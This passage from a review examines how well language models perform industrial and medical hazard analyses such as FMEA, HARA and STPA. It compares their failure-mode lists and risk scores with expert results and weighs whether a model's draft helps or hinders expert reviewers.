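Few-shot examples should be tested separately, given what happened with the Salus tool. A prompt with good rows about pumps and filters may work very well on a water plant, which is mostly pumps and filters, but much less well on a reactor. Researchers could test this by keeping the examples fixed and giving the model a second system that is very different from them.

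## What have models added to expert FMEAs, and can they rank the risks?

For an FMEA, someone can type the list of parts or process steps into a prompt, so a model has less to read from a drawing than in a HAZOP. FMEAs of similar equipment also overlap a lot, since pumps fail in much the same ways from one factory to another. A company with hundreds of old FMEAs might therefore hope that a model can draft the next one.

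### Reproducing FMEAs that experts had written

Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024), in *FMEA Builder*, tested this at IBM with 714 FMEAs of industrial equipment. They kept 72 for the test and took examples from a library of 571 others. Each FMEA has six parts: the *boundary*, which describes what the equipment does and lists its main components; the *failure locations*, where a failure might occur; the physical process behind each failure; its underlying causes; the maintenance tasks; and their schedule.

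The test covered only the boundary and the failure locations. For the boundary, a model received a description of a few words. For the failure locations, it received the boundary that the experts had written. Lynch and colleagues tried three openly available models with no example, with a random FMEA from the library, and with FMEAs of similar equipment. These are the results for the model with the highest recall on each task:

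| Task | Recall, no example | Recall, random example | Recall, similar examples | Precision, similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components (Flan-UL2) | 8% | 11% | 57% | 55% |
| Failure locations (Llama 2) | 23% | 24% | 56% | 60% |

Lynch and colleagues conclude that models can correctly generate over half of an FMEA's key content, but this holds for only two of the six parts, and only with similar examples. For the solvent tank, the test would have covered naming the level sensor, but not how it fails, what happens next or how serious that is.

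Even the best models missed more than 40% of both the components and the failure locations. If a model did both steps unaided, and could name a failure location only for a component already on its list, it would find about 32% of the locations (0.57 × 0.56). The IBM tool is meant to keep the errors from compounding by having an engineer correct each list before the next step.

Lynch and colleagues do not explain how they decided whether two items matched. If their program required identical wording, "shaft seal" would not match "mechanical seal", and the similar examples may have helped partly by showing the model the library's vocabulary. This might explain why Flan-UL2 found only 3% of the failure locations without an example, even though its prompt contained the experts' list of components.

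The models may also have copied much of their output from the examples. This could be tested by comparing them with a program that finds the most similar FMEA in the library and copies its component list. If that program reached a recall of 50%, the language model would have added very little. Lynch and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they note that many types of equipment are not in the library.

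### A radiotherapy system that experts had analysed twice

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) looked for failure modes that experts had missed. It studied the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), a web-based tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston that plans radiotherapy automatically. A clinic uploads a CT scan, and a radiation oncologist approves an order with the prescription. The RPA then outlines the relevant anatomy, a step called contouring, and designs the treatment. Before treating the patient, the clinic downloads the plan, recalculates the radiation dose and does its own quality assurance (QA).

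Two expert teams had already analysed the RPA. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* (Kisling, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) listed 68 failure modes for one kind of cervical cancer treatment. *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA* (Nealon, Balter and colleagues, 2021) listed 290, from an analysis that took twenty 90-minute meetings.

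The new team consisted of medical physicists, software developers and QA engineers, all with at least three years' experience with the RPA. Each member chose ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or one of two open models, and questioned it repeatedly. The team deliberately used different prompts to produce as many ideas as possible. One member gave the model the RPA's user manual and workflow guides, and others asked about particular risks, such as errors in neural networks or in data handling.

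The models produced 190 candidates. The team removed 67 duplicates, rejected 44 candidates as meaningless or irrelevant to the RPA, and kept 79 as new, or 64% of the 123 that weren't duplicates. That is much higher than the 19% to 37% validity of the machine-written HAZOPs, but here people who knew the system had steered the models. The team also drew some fine distinctions. It rejected "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" but kept "responsibility silently deferred to others", which received the second-highest RPN of all.

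Software errors accounted for 40 of the 79 and operator errors for 19. When the team scored them, the average RPN was 36, and only three exceeded 125, the threshold that Nealon and colleagues had used for corrective action. All three concern unclear responsibility for checks:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA step bypassed | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
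| Responsibility silently deferred to others | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 |
| No one designated to validate contours | 6 | 4 | 8 | 192 |

In the first of these, staff assume the RPA has done all the necessary checks, so nobody checks the plan by hand. The RPA has some automatic checks, but they only flag possible errors for a person to review.

The new failure modes were about as serious as the known ones that remained after Nealon and colleagues improved the software and the training. The new ones had an average RPN of 36, and the improvements had lowered the average for the known ones from 56 to 34. Nealon and colleagues had found 21 failure modes above the threshold, compared with three among the new ones, but they counted theirs before making the improvements. The count of three is also sensitive to small changes in scoring. The fourth item on the list, biased output for specific ethnic groups,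 scored 5 × 7 × 3 = 105, and one more point for detectability would have raised it to 140, which is above the threshold.

Nair and colleagues showed the ten highest-scoring failure modes to two groups of RPA users in South Africa. Both groups accepted the three about responsibility as potential risks, but said their own clinics were protected against them. Medical physicists there are responsible for checking plans, and radiation oncologists do a final review. Both groups also agreed that staff could become complacent if they believed the RPA had already checked everything and nobody had clear responsibilities.

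The users thought some other items were unlikely, such as wrong permissions that let the wrong person approve a prescription. They were more concerned about exporting the wrong plan by accident, which was only ninth on the list, and they confirmed that the RPA can struggle with complex anatomy. They had not encountered most of the ten in practice. Their feedback therefore suggests that the top items are plausible, but it provides little evidence about how often they happen and none about the other 69.

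### How new are the new failure modes?

The top item closely resembles one from the second expert FMEA, "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues argue that the causes differ. The listed cause of the earlier item was *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated results, while that of the new item is confusion about who does the check. But a user who skips a check because they believe the software has done it is also relying too heavily on automation.

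"QA step bypassed" looks like a useful refinement of a known failure mode rather than a new hazard. A user who skips the check because a colleague has supposedly done it needs a different remedy from one who trusts the software too much, because training people to distrust the software would not make clear who is responsible for the check.

The fifth and sixth items are "user permissions misconfigured" and "non oncologists accept prescription", each with an RPN of 90. Kisling and colleagues had already listed a similar failure, approval by staff without the correct rights because of a shared login or wrong permissions, and gave it an RPN of 180. At least three of the top six therefore have close counterparts in the earlier analyses. The proportion may be lower further down the list, since experts are more likely to have already thought of the serious failures.

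The study also had no group that searched again without a model. A third session might have added many failure modes anyway, as the second group at the warfarin clinic did. In *Implementing Generative AI in Radiation Oncology*, Faught, Klages and colleagues had six medical physicists separately list what could go wrong if their group used a language model as an adviser on clinical policies. Together the physicists found 22 failure modes. Only one appeared on all six lists, and 11 appeared on a single list. On average, each physicist thought of nearly two that the other five missed, which gives an idea of how much one more person can add.

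Faught and colleagues then asked a language model to analyse the same use. Six of the ten failure modes it returned were already on the physicists' combined list, and four were new. A seventh physicist would probably have added about two, so the model did well if all four were valid, but Faught and colleagues do not report whether they were. The test produced only one list, on a topic people write about a lot.

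People can also add failure modes to a long list. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* (Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues, 2026) combined a database of 419 failure modes with a GPT-4o chatbot. During the trial, users submitted 14 failure modes, several of which were not in the database. One was scheduling two different forms of radiotherapy for the same patient on the same day. The study does not compare the chatbot with an expert FMEA. In seven test answers, the chatbot suggested plausible safeguards, but every answer contained invented or overly specific details, most often in references to guidelines.

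Even a simple program can generate failure modes that an expert finds useful. *i-SART*, by Silvis-Cividjian, Zhou and colleagues, describes an earlier student project that generated radiotherapy failure modes with GPT-3 and with a Markov chain, a simple program that strings words together based on which words follow each other in existing lists. One expert reviewed eleven items from each and found four of GPT-3's and six of the Markov chain's useful.

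One of those six was that the patient's head is not in an ideal position. The expert had seen this many times, but said she would never have thought of it unprompted. Eleven items per program are too few to show which program was better, but the test does show that text from a program with no knowledge of radiotherapy can remind an expert of a real problem. An expert saying that they would not have thought of a model's suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the model understands the system.

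In Nair and colleagues' study, people supplied some of the ideas through their questions. A developer who asks about neural network errors has already decided where to look, and the model fills in the details. Experts could also have identified the theme of the top three without the model. *Multicentre prospective risk analysis* (2025), an FMEA of another fully automated radiotherapy workflow, placed the higher risks in the same area, where people interact with the system.

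Still, 79 is a large number of additions to a system with two earlier FMEAs, and the models probably did help.

Nobody measured how many of the earlier failure modes the models would have found. Nair and colleagues say they removed the already known ones, but do not count them separately. If these were among the 190 candidates, they were counted as duplicates, and there were at most 67 of them, or 23% of Nealon and colleagues' 290. If the team removed them before counting, there is no such limit. Even the 23% would not be a fair measure of recall, because the staff were looking for new failure modes. A clinic with no expert FMEA therefore cannot learn from this study how much it would miss by relying on a model.

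### Models' risk scores against the experts'

The models also scored each failure mode for severity, occurrence and detectability. Nair and colleagues' experts then agreed on their own scores without reviewing the models' scores during the discussion. The averages for the 79 failure modes were:

| Score | Models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detectability | 5.4 | 2.8 |
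| RPN | 110 | 36 |

The models rated the failures as more severe and harder to detect than the experts did, though slightly less frequent. Because the RPN is the product of the three ratings, the differences in severity and detectability multiply, and the models' average RPN was three times the experts'.

Some of this gap comes from how the team handled duplicates. When two models proposed the same failure mode with different RPNs, the team kept the higher RPN as a precaution. With 67 duplicates, this rule could have raised the models' average considerably, but Nair and colleagues do not report by how much.

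How much harm inflated scores do depends on how a team uses them. If every RPN were exactly three times too high, the order would stay the same, so a team that works down the list from the top would lose nothing. But a team that acts on every RPN above 125 would have to address every failure mode that the experts scored at 42 or more. That includes all of the experts' top ten, the lowest of which scored 70, so the number of urgent items would rise from three to at least ten. Tripling the threshold to 375 would bring it back to three.

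But the models also ranked the failure modes in a different order from the experts. Nair and colleagues measured this with the *concordance index*, the share of pairs of failure modes in which the models and the experts rate the same one as riskier. Random ordering would give about 0.5. The index was 0.53, so, ignoring ties, the models and experts agreed on about 1,630 of the 3,081 pairs that the 79 failure modes form.

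An index of 0.53 is barely better than chance, although Nair and colleagues call it modest agreement, and changing the threshold cannot improve it. If a clinic had time to deal with only ten failure modes, choosing them at random would include one or two of the experts' top ten. The index gives little reason to expect many more from the models' top ten.

However, the index may understate how well each model ranked its own suggestions. Each team member had a model score the suggestions it had made, and the scoring prompts differed. If one model scored everything high and another scored everything low, the combined order would be poor even if each had ranked its own suggestions perfectly. A better test would have one model score all 79 suggestions with the same prompt.

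### Better at ideas than at numbers

Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, had experts judge a model's failure modes and its scores separately. In November 2023, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for FMEAs of six consumer products, including fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. Thirteen product safety professionals provided 24 assessments covering five of the products. They rated each part of the output from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

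| Part of the FMEA | Average rating | Rated poor or fair |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the failure modes | 3.38 | 21% |
| Correctness of the failure modes | 3.25 | 29% |
| Severity scores | 2.58 | 54% |
| Occurrence scores | 2.35 | 70% |
| Detectability scores | 2.30 | 65% |

Experts rated the lists higher than the numbers, but these ratings are overall impressions and do not measure recall. One expert pointed out that the list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, a part so critical that an outside party must inspect it regularly.

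ChatGPT also confused failure modes with their causes. For the hammer, it listed a slippery grip as a failure mode, but an expert objected that the failure is losing hold of the hammer, and a slippery grip is only one possible cause. This can distort the ranking as well as the list, because one accident may appear in several rows, each with its own RPN.

Some experts thought the scores were too high, as in Nair and colleagues' study. One wrote that ChatGPT scored nearly all the hazards as very likely and hard to detect. But another complained that a drainage fault that could flood a house got a severity of only 5, and a third saw no reason why various strangulation hazards had different scores. Errors in both directions change the ranking, so a team cannot correct them by scaling every score down. ChatGPT gave no reasons for its scores, which made them hard to check. Collier and colleagues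 advise managers to save each version of the output, because the same prompt can produce different numbers.

ChatGPT was more inventive with protective measures. Of the 114 it suggested, 63 would remove the hazard through design, 17 would guard against it, and 34 were warnings or training. That is a better balance than in the machine-written HAZOPs, which relied heavily on procedures. But some ideas were impractical, such as building eye protection into a hammer or keeping fire extinguishers wherever people use whiteboard markers.

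ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model and the survey was small, so the exact ratings matter less than the contrast between ideas and numbers. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) also lists inconsistent scores as a limitation of language models in FMEA.

### Can examples teach a model to rank risks?

In *Safety Risk Analysis with Generative Large-Language Models*, Koufigar, Nguyen and colleagues report the most favourable result for a model's scoring. They gave GPT-5 the descriptions of 112 radiotherapy failure modes for which a professional task group had published consensus scores, using 54 as examples and 58 to test the model.

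Without examples, GPT-5's scores were unreliable, and with several of the prompts its agreement with the experts was close to zero or negative. The best combination of examples and other prompting techniques produced a rank correlation of 0.66 for the RPN. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, GPT-5 and the experts would put about 74% of pairs of risks in the same order, compared with 53% in Nair and colleagues' study. A team could use this ranking for a first sort, but about a quarter of the pairs would be in the wrong order.

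The figure may be slightly too high because it comes from the best of several prompts. Memorisation is a smaller worry because, although the experts' scores were public, a model that had memorised them should have done well without examples.

GPT-5 agreed with the experts least on detectability, with a kappa of 0.48, compared with 0.58 for severity and 0.64 for occurrence. Koufigar and colleagues explain that detectability depends on how a particular institution works. In the South African clinics, a physicist and an oncologist both look at each plan, so they would probably catch an error that could go unnoticed in a clinic with one overworked reviewer. Without information about these checks, a model can only guess the detectability score.

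Experts from different institutions have the same difficulty. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, they found it easier to agree on severity and occurrence than on detectability, even after discussion. Sarchosoglou and colleagues show users of their toolkit only the severity of each failure mode, because the data on occurrence and detectability were too limited and inconsistent. Koufigar and colleagues suggest training the model further on the task, but describing the clinic's checks in the prompt would be a simpler first step.

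Experts on the same panel can also disagree widely, as they did in the lung radiotherapy FMEA. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, an FMEA by medical physicists and radiation therapists, the highest RPN from any individual rater was 320, while the highest average across all raters was 142.

It is also uncertain whether the experts' lower scores were right. Nair and colleagues' team included developers of the RPA, who may have been too confident that someone would notice its errors. Other experts have probably scored failures too high. Shebl and colleagues found that hospital teams mostly gave failures a severity of 5 to 7, while reports of similar incidents recorded minor harm or none. In Faught and colleagues' study, the physicists themselves scored 14 of their 22 failure modes at 125 or more. For the six that the model also listed, the model's and the physicists' RPNs differed by as much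 as 144 but always fell on the same side of the threshold.

Real failure data would be a better standard than either side's opinion. Kisling and colleagues had tested the RPA on about 500 patient scans, so they could base some occurrence scores on counts. For example, they gave a 6 to an algorithm error that happened twice in those tests. The materials Nair and colleagues mention giving a model were manuals and workflow guides, which explain how the RPA should work but not how often it fails.

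## Do newer models, retrieval and teams of agents do better?

The ChatGPT of January 2023 made errors in 46 of its 78 answers about water heaters. Far stronger models have replaced it, so that error rate is no guide to current ones. How much better the newer models are at hazard analysis is hard to tell, because researchers have rarely given old and new models the same test:

| Models | Task | Tested by |
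|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, January 2023 | Unsafe control actions (UCAs) of water heaters | Diemert and Weber |
| ChatGPT 3.5, November 2023 | FMEAs of consumer products | Collier and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, 2024 | STPA hazards of a satellite | Thomas |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama, Gemini | HAZOP worksheets | Lee and colleagues |
| ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two open models | New failure modes in radiotherapy | Nair and colleagues |
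| GPT-5 | Risk scores in radiotherapy | Koufigar and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 and eight others | Risk analysis of cars | Wu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and six older models | STPA, including an STPA of an AI tool | Tetteh and colleagues |

Any difference between two rows could come from the task, the scoring or the amount of human help as easily as from the model. The clearest comparison under the same scoring is the ChatP&ID test, in which GPT-5 read an image of a plant drawing better than GPT-4o. The improvement is real, but it covers one step of a HAZOP and one company's models.

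### Nine recent models on the car industry's analyses

The largest test of recent models uses *hazard analysis and risk assessment* (HARA), the method that the standard ISO 26262 prescribes for cars. Engineers take a malfunction, such as a car accelerating by itself, and place it in a driving situation. They describe the accident that could follow and rate three things:

- **Severity (S0 to S3):** how badly the accident could injure people.
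- **Exposure (E0 to E4):** how often cars are in that driving situation.
- **Controllability (C0 to C3):** how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid harm.

A table in the standard turns the three ratings into a risk class, which determines how strict the later safety requirements are. The table amounts to a sum:

$$S + E + C = 7 \rightarrow \text{A}, \quad 8 \rightarrow \text{B}, \quad 9 \rightarrow \text{C}, \quad 10 \rightarrow \text{D}$$

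Ordinary quality management is enough if the sum is lower or any rating is zero. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts rated it S3, E4 and C1, which adds up to 8, or class B. A model gave the same ratings for severity and exposure but gave C3 instead of C1, apparently because it did not account for how much room the driver had to react. This mistake moved the case to class D, the strictest.

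The dataset, SAFARI, contains 3,000 cases that certified safety engineers wrote in workshops for real industrial projects. All concern the same malfunction, unintended drive force, in different combinations of road, weather, traffic and speed. Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, and two versions each of DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5. With each test case, the model received three solved cases from another part of the dataset.

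The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, scoring from 0.96 to 1.00 when they answered without writing out their reasoning. Their descriptions of the hazardous event scored far lower, with a best average of 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 1.8 on the judge model's original scale of 1 to 5). Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as generally good at this task.

The model's usual mistake was to leave out the circumstances. In one case, the experts described a car that gains drive force on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. It got the malfunction and the collision right but omitted the distance, which affects whether the driver can brake in time.

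The score may be too low, though. The scenario printed with this example gives the distance but doesn't mention a slope, so the model may have lost credit for a detail it wasn't given. And no one has shown that an engineer would also have given these descriptions 1.8 out of 5.

For the ratings, Wu and colleagues included a useful comparison, a simple program with a few fixed rules. It assigns S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, for example, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed. These are the macro-F1 scores, again without written reasoning:

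| Rating | Simple program | Weakest model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.393 | 0.514 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.210 | 0.318 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.080 | 0.216 |
| Risk class | 0.171 | 0.135 | 0.261 |

The program beat three of the nine models on severity and four on controllability, although its controllability rule only outputs C0 or C2. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, the program beat all nine on both. But writing out their reasoning helped eight of the nine models estimate how quickly the car must respond to the fault.

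Larger models did not always score higher in SAFARI. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.259 for the risk class, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.208. The smaller Qwen3.5 model also scored higher than the larger one. SAFARI includes no models from 2023 or 2024, so we can't tell from it whether newer models have improved on those.

Engineers seem to agree with each other much more often than models choose the right risk class. Two reviewers checked each case and agreed on about 90% of the content before a senior engineer settled the rest, while no model got more than 53% of the risk classes right. The comparison is biased in the engineers' favor, because checking an existing rating is easier than choosing one from scratch.

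### What HARA scores mean for the other methods

SAFARI gives each model the malfunction and the driving situation, so the model never has to find a hazard. Its scores therefore don't show how many HAZOP deviations, UCAs or failure modes a current model would miss.

They are more relevant to the scoring in an FMEA. Severity means much the same in both methods. Exposure measures how often the car is in a certain situation, while FMEA's occurrence score measures how often a part fails. Controllability and detectability also differ, but both depend on what people would notice and do in a particular setting. GPT-5 agreed with radiotherapy experts least on detectability, and in SAFARI the best score for controllability was lower than the best score for any other rating. Two very different datasets therefore suggest that models have trouble judging whether a person would step in.

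The missing circumstances matter for STPA because every UCA needs a context. If a model tends to leave them out, an engineer would have to complete its UCAs. But an STPA prompt can ask for the context, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether a similar request would have fixed their models' descriptions.

### Putting documents into the prompt

Some errors come from missing information. A model cannot know that the solvent tank's vent opens next to a furnace if the drawing doesn't show it. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, usually called retrieval or RAG, is a way to supply such facts from a company's own documents:

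1. A program splits the manuals, standards and old analyses into short passages. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the engineer's question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
3. It puts those passages into the prompt, and the model answers with them in view.

The second step can fail because a question like "What are the hazards of this tank?" doesn't resemble the page of the site plan that mentions the furnace. One solution is *hypothetical document embeddings* (HyDE). The model first makes up an answer, such as "Solvent vapour from the vent could reach an ignition source", and the program searches for real passages that resemble it. This works well if the made-up answer describes a relevant hazard, but the search may still miss the furnace if the answer doesn't mention ignition.

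Retrieval was the main technique in only 15 of the 90 papers that Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed, while 38 relied mainly on prompting. Eight of the 15 retrieval papers dealt with FMEA, four with HARA and none with STPA.

In *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes its HARA tool, which divides the work into phases. An engineer writes a short description of the system, and the tool turns it into a list of what the system should do. The engineer corrects this list before the tool proposes any hazards. The proposals follow categories based on safety standards and come in a fixed format, so the engineer can quickly remove duplicates and irrelevant items. In the last phase, the tool suggests risk ratings for the remaining hazards.

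A conference abstract with the same title, *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification*, reports a test of this approach on work shared by people and machines in a factory. A related tool added retrieval and HyDE to the first two phases. It produced better and more clearly structured hazards than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than traditional workshops. Its list was still less complete than one made by experts alone.

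This is encouraging for a first draft, but the test covered one limited case, and the abstract gives no figures for the size of the shortfall. It is also unclear how much retrieval contributed, because the tool differed from the ordinary model in several ways. For example, an engineer had corrected its description of the system, which could have improved the list of hazards even without retrieval. Running the same workflow with retrieval switched off would show how much it contributed.

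IBM's FMEA test came closer to isolating the effect, because FMEAs of similar equipment raised recall far more than a random FMEA did. Relevant examples may not be enough, though. In SAFARI, the models had three solved cases in every prompt and still rated the risks poorly.

Retrieval also cannot supply what nobody wrote down, such as the risks outside the warfarin clinic's diagram of its own tasks.

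### Several models and automatic checks

An engineer who distrusts one model can ask several, or have one model draft an analysis and another criticise it. Gangopadhyay and colleagues see a shift towards multi-step and multi-agent systems, such as Liang and Sin's HAZOP workflow, and consider it useful because safety analysis also has many steps. But they found that developers had tested many of these systems on only a few examples, and that there was too little evidence that the results are repeatable or useful to experts.

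How the answers are combined matters a great deal. Suppose three models each have a 20% chance of finding an obscure hazard, independently of one another. If the engineer keeps every item that any model lists, the chance of catching the hazard is 49%. If the engineer keeps only items that at least two models list, it falls to 10%, which is worse than using a single model:

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49 \qquad\qquad 3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 \approx 0.10$$

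Majority voting is good at removing items that only one model made up, but it also removes the unusual hazards that make a second model useful. Keeping every item preserves those hazards, but the false items accumulate. The gain from a second model will usually be smaller than this calculation suggests, because models are trained on much of the same text and tend to miss the same hazards.

Tetteh and colleagues avoid majority voting in their STPA tool, although they use the word "voting". The tool compares the models' analyses and shows the engineer where they disagree. To do this, it has to recognise the same item in different words. An early version compared the items' labels and reported total disagreement, because the models had given different names to the same controllers. The current version removes common words such as "the" from two items, A and B, and measures how much the remaining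 words overlap:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{words in both A and B}}{\text{words in A or B}}$$

A value above 0.4 can count as a match. In the tank example, "controller keeps pump running when tank is full" and "controller keeps pump running when tank is empty" share five of seven words and score 0.71, though they describe different situations. "Solvent overflows because the controller never stops the pump" means nearly the same as the first item but scores only 0.2 against it. When Tetteh and colleagues used another program to compare meanings, the match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most kinds of item. An engineer therefore can't assume that the tool's disagreement rate is accurate.

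The tool also gives the model a written set of principles, which its developers call a constitution. Twenty-one concern the analysis, such as "do not invent standards" or "give every safety constraint a measurable condition". Eight more concern the tool itself, such as keeping a log of every request to a model. Ordinary software then checks the finished analysis against some of these principles.

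To test the principles, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests that tempt a model into bad practice, such as citing a made-up standard or skipping a type of UCA. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score rose from 1.03 without principles to 1.85 with the 21 principles about the analysis. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no measurable effect. Specific instructions therefore seem to prevent the faults they address, although the developers wrote the scoring rubric themselves.

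None of this guarantees a safe analysis. For example, the constraint "The controller shall stop the pump within 200 milliseconds when the level reaches 99%" names who is responsible and has a measurable condition, so it would pass those two checks. But with the faster pump, solvent reaches the vent about four seconds after the level reaches 99%, so if the pump takes ten seconds to run down, the tank still overflows. Banning vague words like "timely" may also lead a model to make up a number. The tool partly guards against this by prompting for the evidence behind each item, but an engineer still has to judge that evidence.

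### Does a second model find more?

Tetteh and colleagues also had their tool carry out an STPA of itself. A program then searched the results for wording related to the 29 principles. If a hazard mentioned an unrecorded request to a model, for example, the principle about keeping a log counted as found. All the models had the same system description and instructions:

| Model | Principles about the analysis (of 21) | Principles about the tool (of 8) | UCAs |
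|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 3 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 1 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 8 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 248 |
| All four together | 17 | 8 | |

Adding the other three models to Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve the result on this measure. In a separate run, combining Sonnet with the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave 18 and 8, compared with 17 and 8 for Opus alone. Choosing a good model mattered much more here than adding a second one. However, the measure covers only 29 broad themes, so it would not count dozens of new UCAs that a second model found within those themes.

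Tetteh and colleagues emphasise the gap between their strong pair, Opus and Sonnet, and a weak pair of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which found 12 and 3. The pairs differ in company as well as generation, so the gap may not reflect progress between generations. Within the strong pair, the older Sonnet found 16 and 8, one principle fewer than Opus.

The differences in the number of UCAs probably arose before the models began identifying UCAs. All the totals are multiples of four, the number of slots per command, so they probably count every slot, including those marked not applicable. If so, GPT-4o's control structure had 12 commands and Sonnet's had 62. The slots made both models address every command they had listed, but nothing required GPT-4o to list the other 50. It may not have needed to, since some of Sonnet's commands may have been trivial or repeated.

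Only an expert analysis of the same system could settle this, and Tetteh and colleagues had none. They call their coverage figures internally consistent rather than externally validated. In one experiment, they expanded the system description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, and coverage of the principles about the tool rose from three to all eight. An engineer who mistook coverage for recall would conclude that the longer description had made the analysis far more complete.

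### Do repeated runs agree?

An analysis that changes each time someone runs it is hard to review or defend. Several of the tests in the table used only one conversation, so they don't measure how much results vary between attempts.

Tetteh and colleagues repeated many of their runs. They set the models' *temperature* to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word. They also tried three *seeds*, the numbers that control any remaining randomness. They tested four models on a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the number of UCAs was at most 12% of the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same results every time.

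Runs that produce similar numbers of UCAs don't necessarily produce the same UCAs, however. When the two GPT-4o models analysed the tool itself, the standard deviation of the number of UCAs fell from 18% of the average without any principles to 2.4% with the full set. But the runs agreed less on which themes they covered, with kappa falling from 0.75 to 0.54. Three runs are too few to establish that the principles made the content less consistent.

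Repetition also changed one of the study's conclusions. In an early run with looser settings, the analysis covered all eight principles about the tool only when the prompt contained the full set, which made the principles look very effective. With the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, the analysis covered six of the eight when the prompt contained no principles and three when it contained them all.

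## Do an expert and a model together do better than the expert alone?

Researchers who test models on hazard analysis usually recommend using them as assistants. Diemert and Weber call this co-hazard analysis, and Qi and colleagues thought it might outperform experts working alone.

No published trial seems to have tested this by randomly assigning safety engineers to analyse the same system with or without a language model, then counting the hazards each group found. The best substitutes are a theoretical model, a study with no comparison group, and controlled trials from code review and medicine.

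### When a draft costs more than it adds

Suppose a system has 20 hazards. An expert working alone finds 14 of them (70%) and a model finds 10 (50%). If the searches are independent, the model finds half of the six hazards that the expert missed, so the merged lists contain 17 hazards, or 85%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.7)(1 - 0.5) = 0.85$$

Now suppose the expert reads the model's list first and then looks for what is missing. An expert whose search was unaffected by the draft would find seven of the other ten hazards, for the same total of 17. If reading the draft halves what the expert finds, the total falls to 67.5%, slightly worse than the expert alone:

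$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.675$$

The expert has to add at least four of those seven hazards to get back to 14. The draft therefore does harm if it makes the expert miss more than three of the seven, or about 43%.

Assuming independence overstates how much the model adds. If the model mostly finds obvious hazards, the expert might have found nine of its ten anyway, and merging their separate lists would give only 15 hazards. An expert who started from the model's draft would have just five left to add, and would need to find four of them to match the 14 that the expert finds alone. Starting from the draft would therefore do harm if it made the expert miss more than 20% of those five.

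### Siddique's model

Siddique offers a more detailed version of this argument in *The Competence Shadow*, from March 2026. The paper defines quality as the share of all the system's safety issues that the finished analysis identifies. It then proposes four ways in which a model's draft could reduce what a reviewer adds, and gives each an illustrative value:

| Mechanism | How it would work | Share of ability kept |
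|---|---|---|
| Framing | The draft lists failed parts, so the engineer thinks of more failed parts and never asks about a faster pump | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the listed items takes up 70% of the effort, which leaves 30% for finding others | 0.3 |
| Doubt | The engineer thinks of a hazard that isn't in the draft, assumes the model had a reason to omit it, and drops it | 0.7 |
| Shorter schedules | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the analysis from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 |

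Siddique multiplies the four values. The product, *s*, is about 0.10, so the reviewer keeps only a tenth of their usual ability to find what the model missed. If an expert alone finds a share $q_h$ of the issues and the model finds $q_{AI}$, then *k* experts who review the model's draft are expected to find

$$Q = q_{AI} + (1 - q_{AI})\left[1 - (1 - s\,q_h)^k\right]$$

With one expert who would find 85% alone and a model that finds 65%, the result is 68%, or 17 percentage points below the expert alone. For a single reviewer, the draft does no harm only if

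$$q_{AI} \geq \frac{q_h(1 - s)}{1 - s\,q_h}$$

With Siddique's values, the model would have to find about 84% of the issues, nearly as many as the expert, for the two together to match the expert alone. The paper gives 74%, which does not follow from its own formula. If the model found 74%, the two together would find only 76%. In the simpler example above, where the draft halves the number of issues the expert finds, the threshold is 54%, just above the model's 50%.

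These results depend on the values in the table, which nobody has measured in safety engineering. Siddique acknowledges this and chose values that were plausible given research on how people rely on automation. The paper therefore shows that starting from a draft could make an analysis worse, but not that this happens in hazard analysis or how large the effect is.

The 90% loss may be an overestimate. Multiplying the values may count the same loss twice, since an engineer with little time to search will probably also search more narrowly. The formula also assumes that 30% of the effort yields 30% of the finds. People tend to find the easy hazards early, but many of those would already be in the draft.

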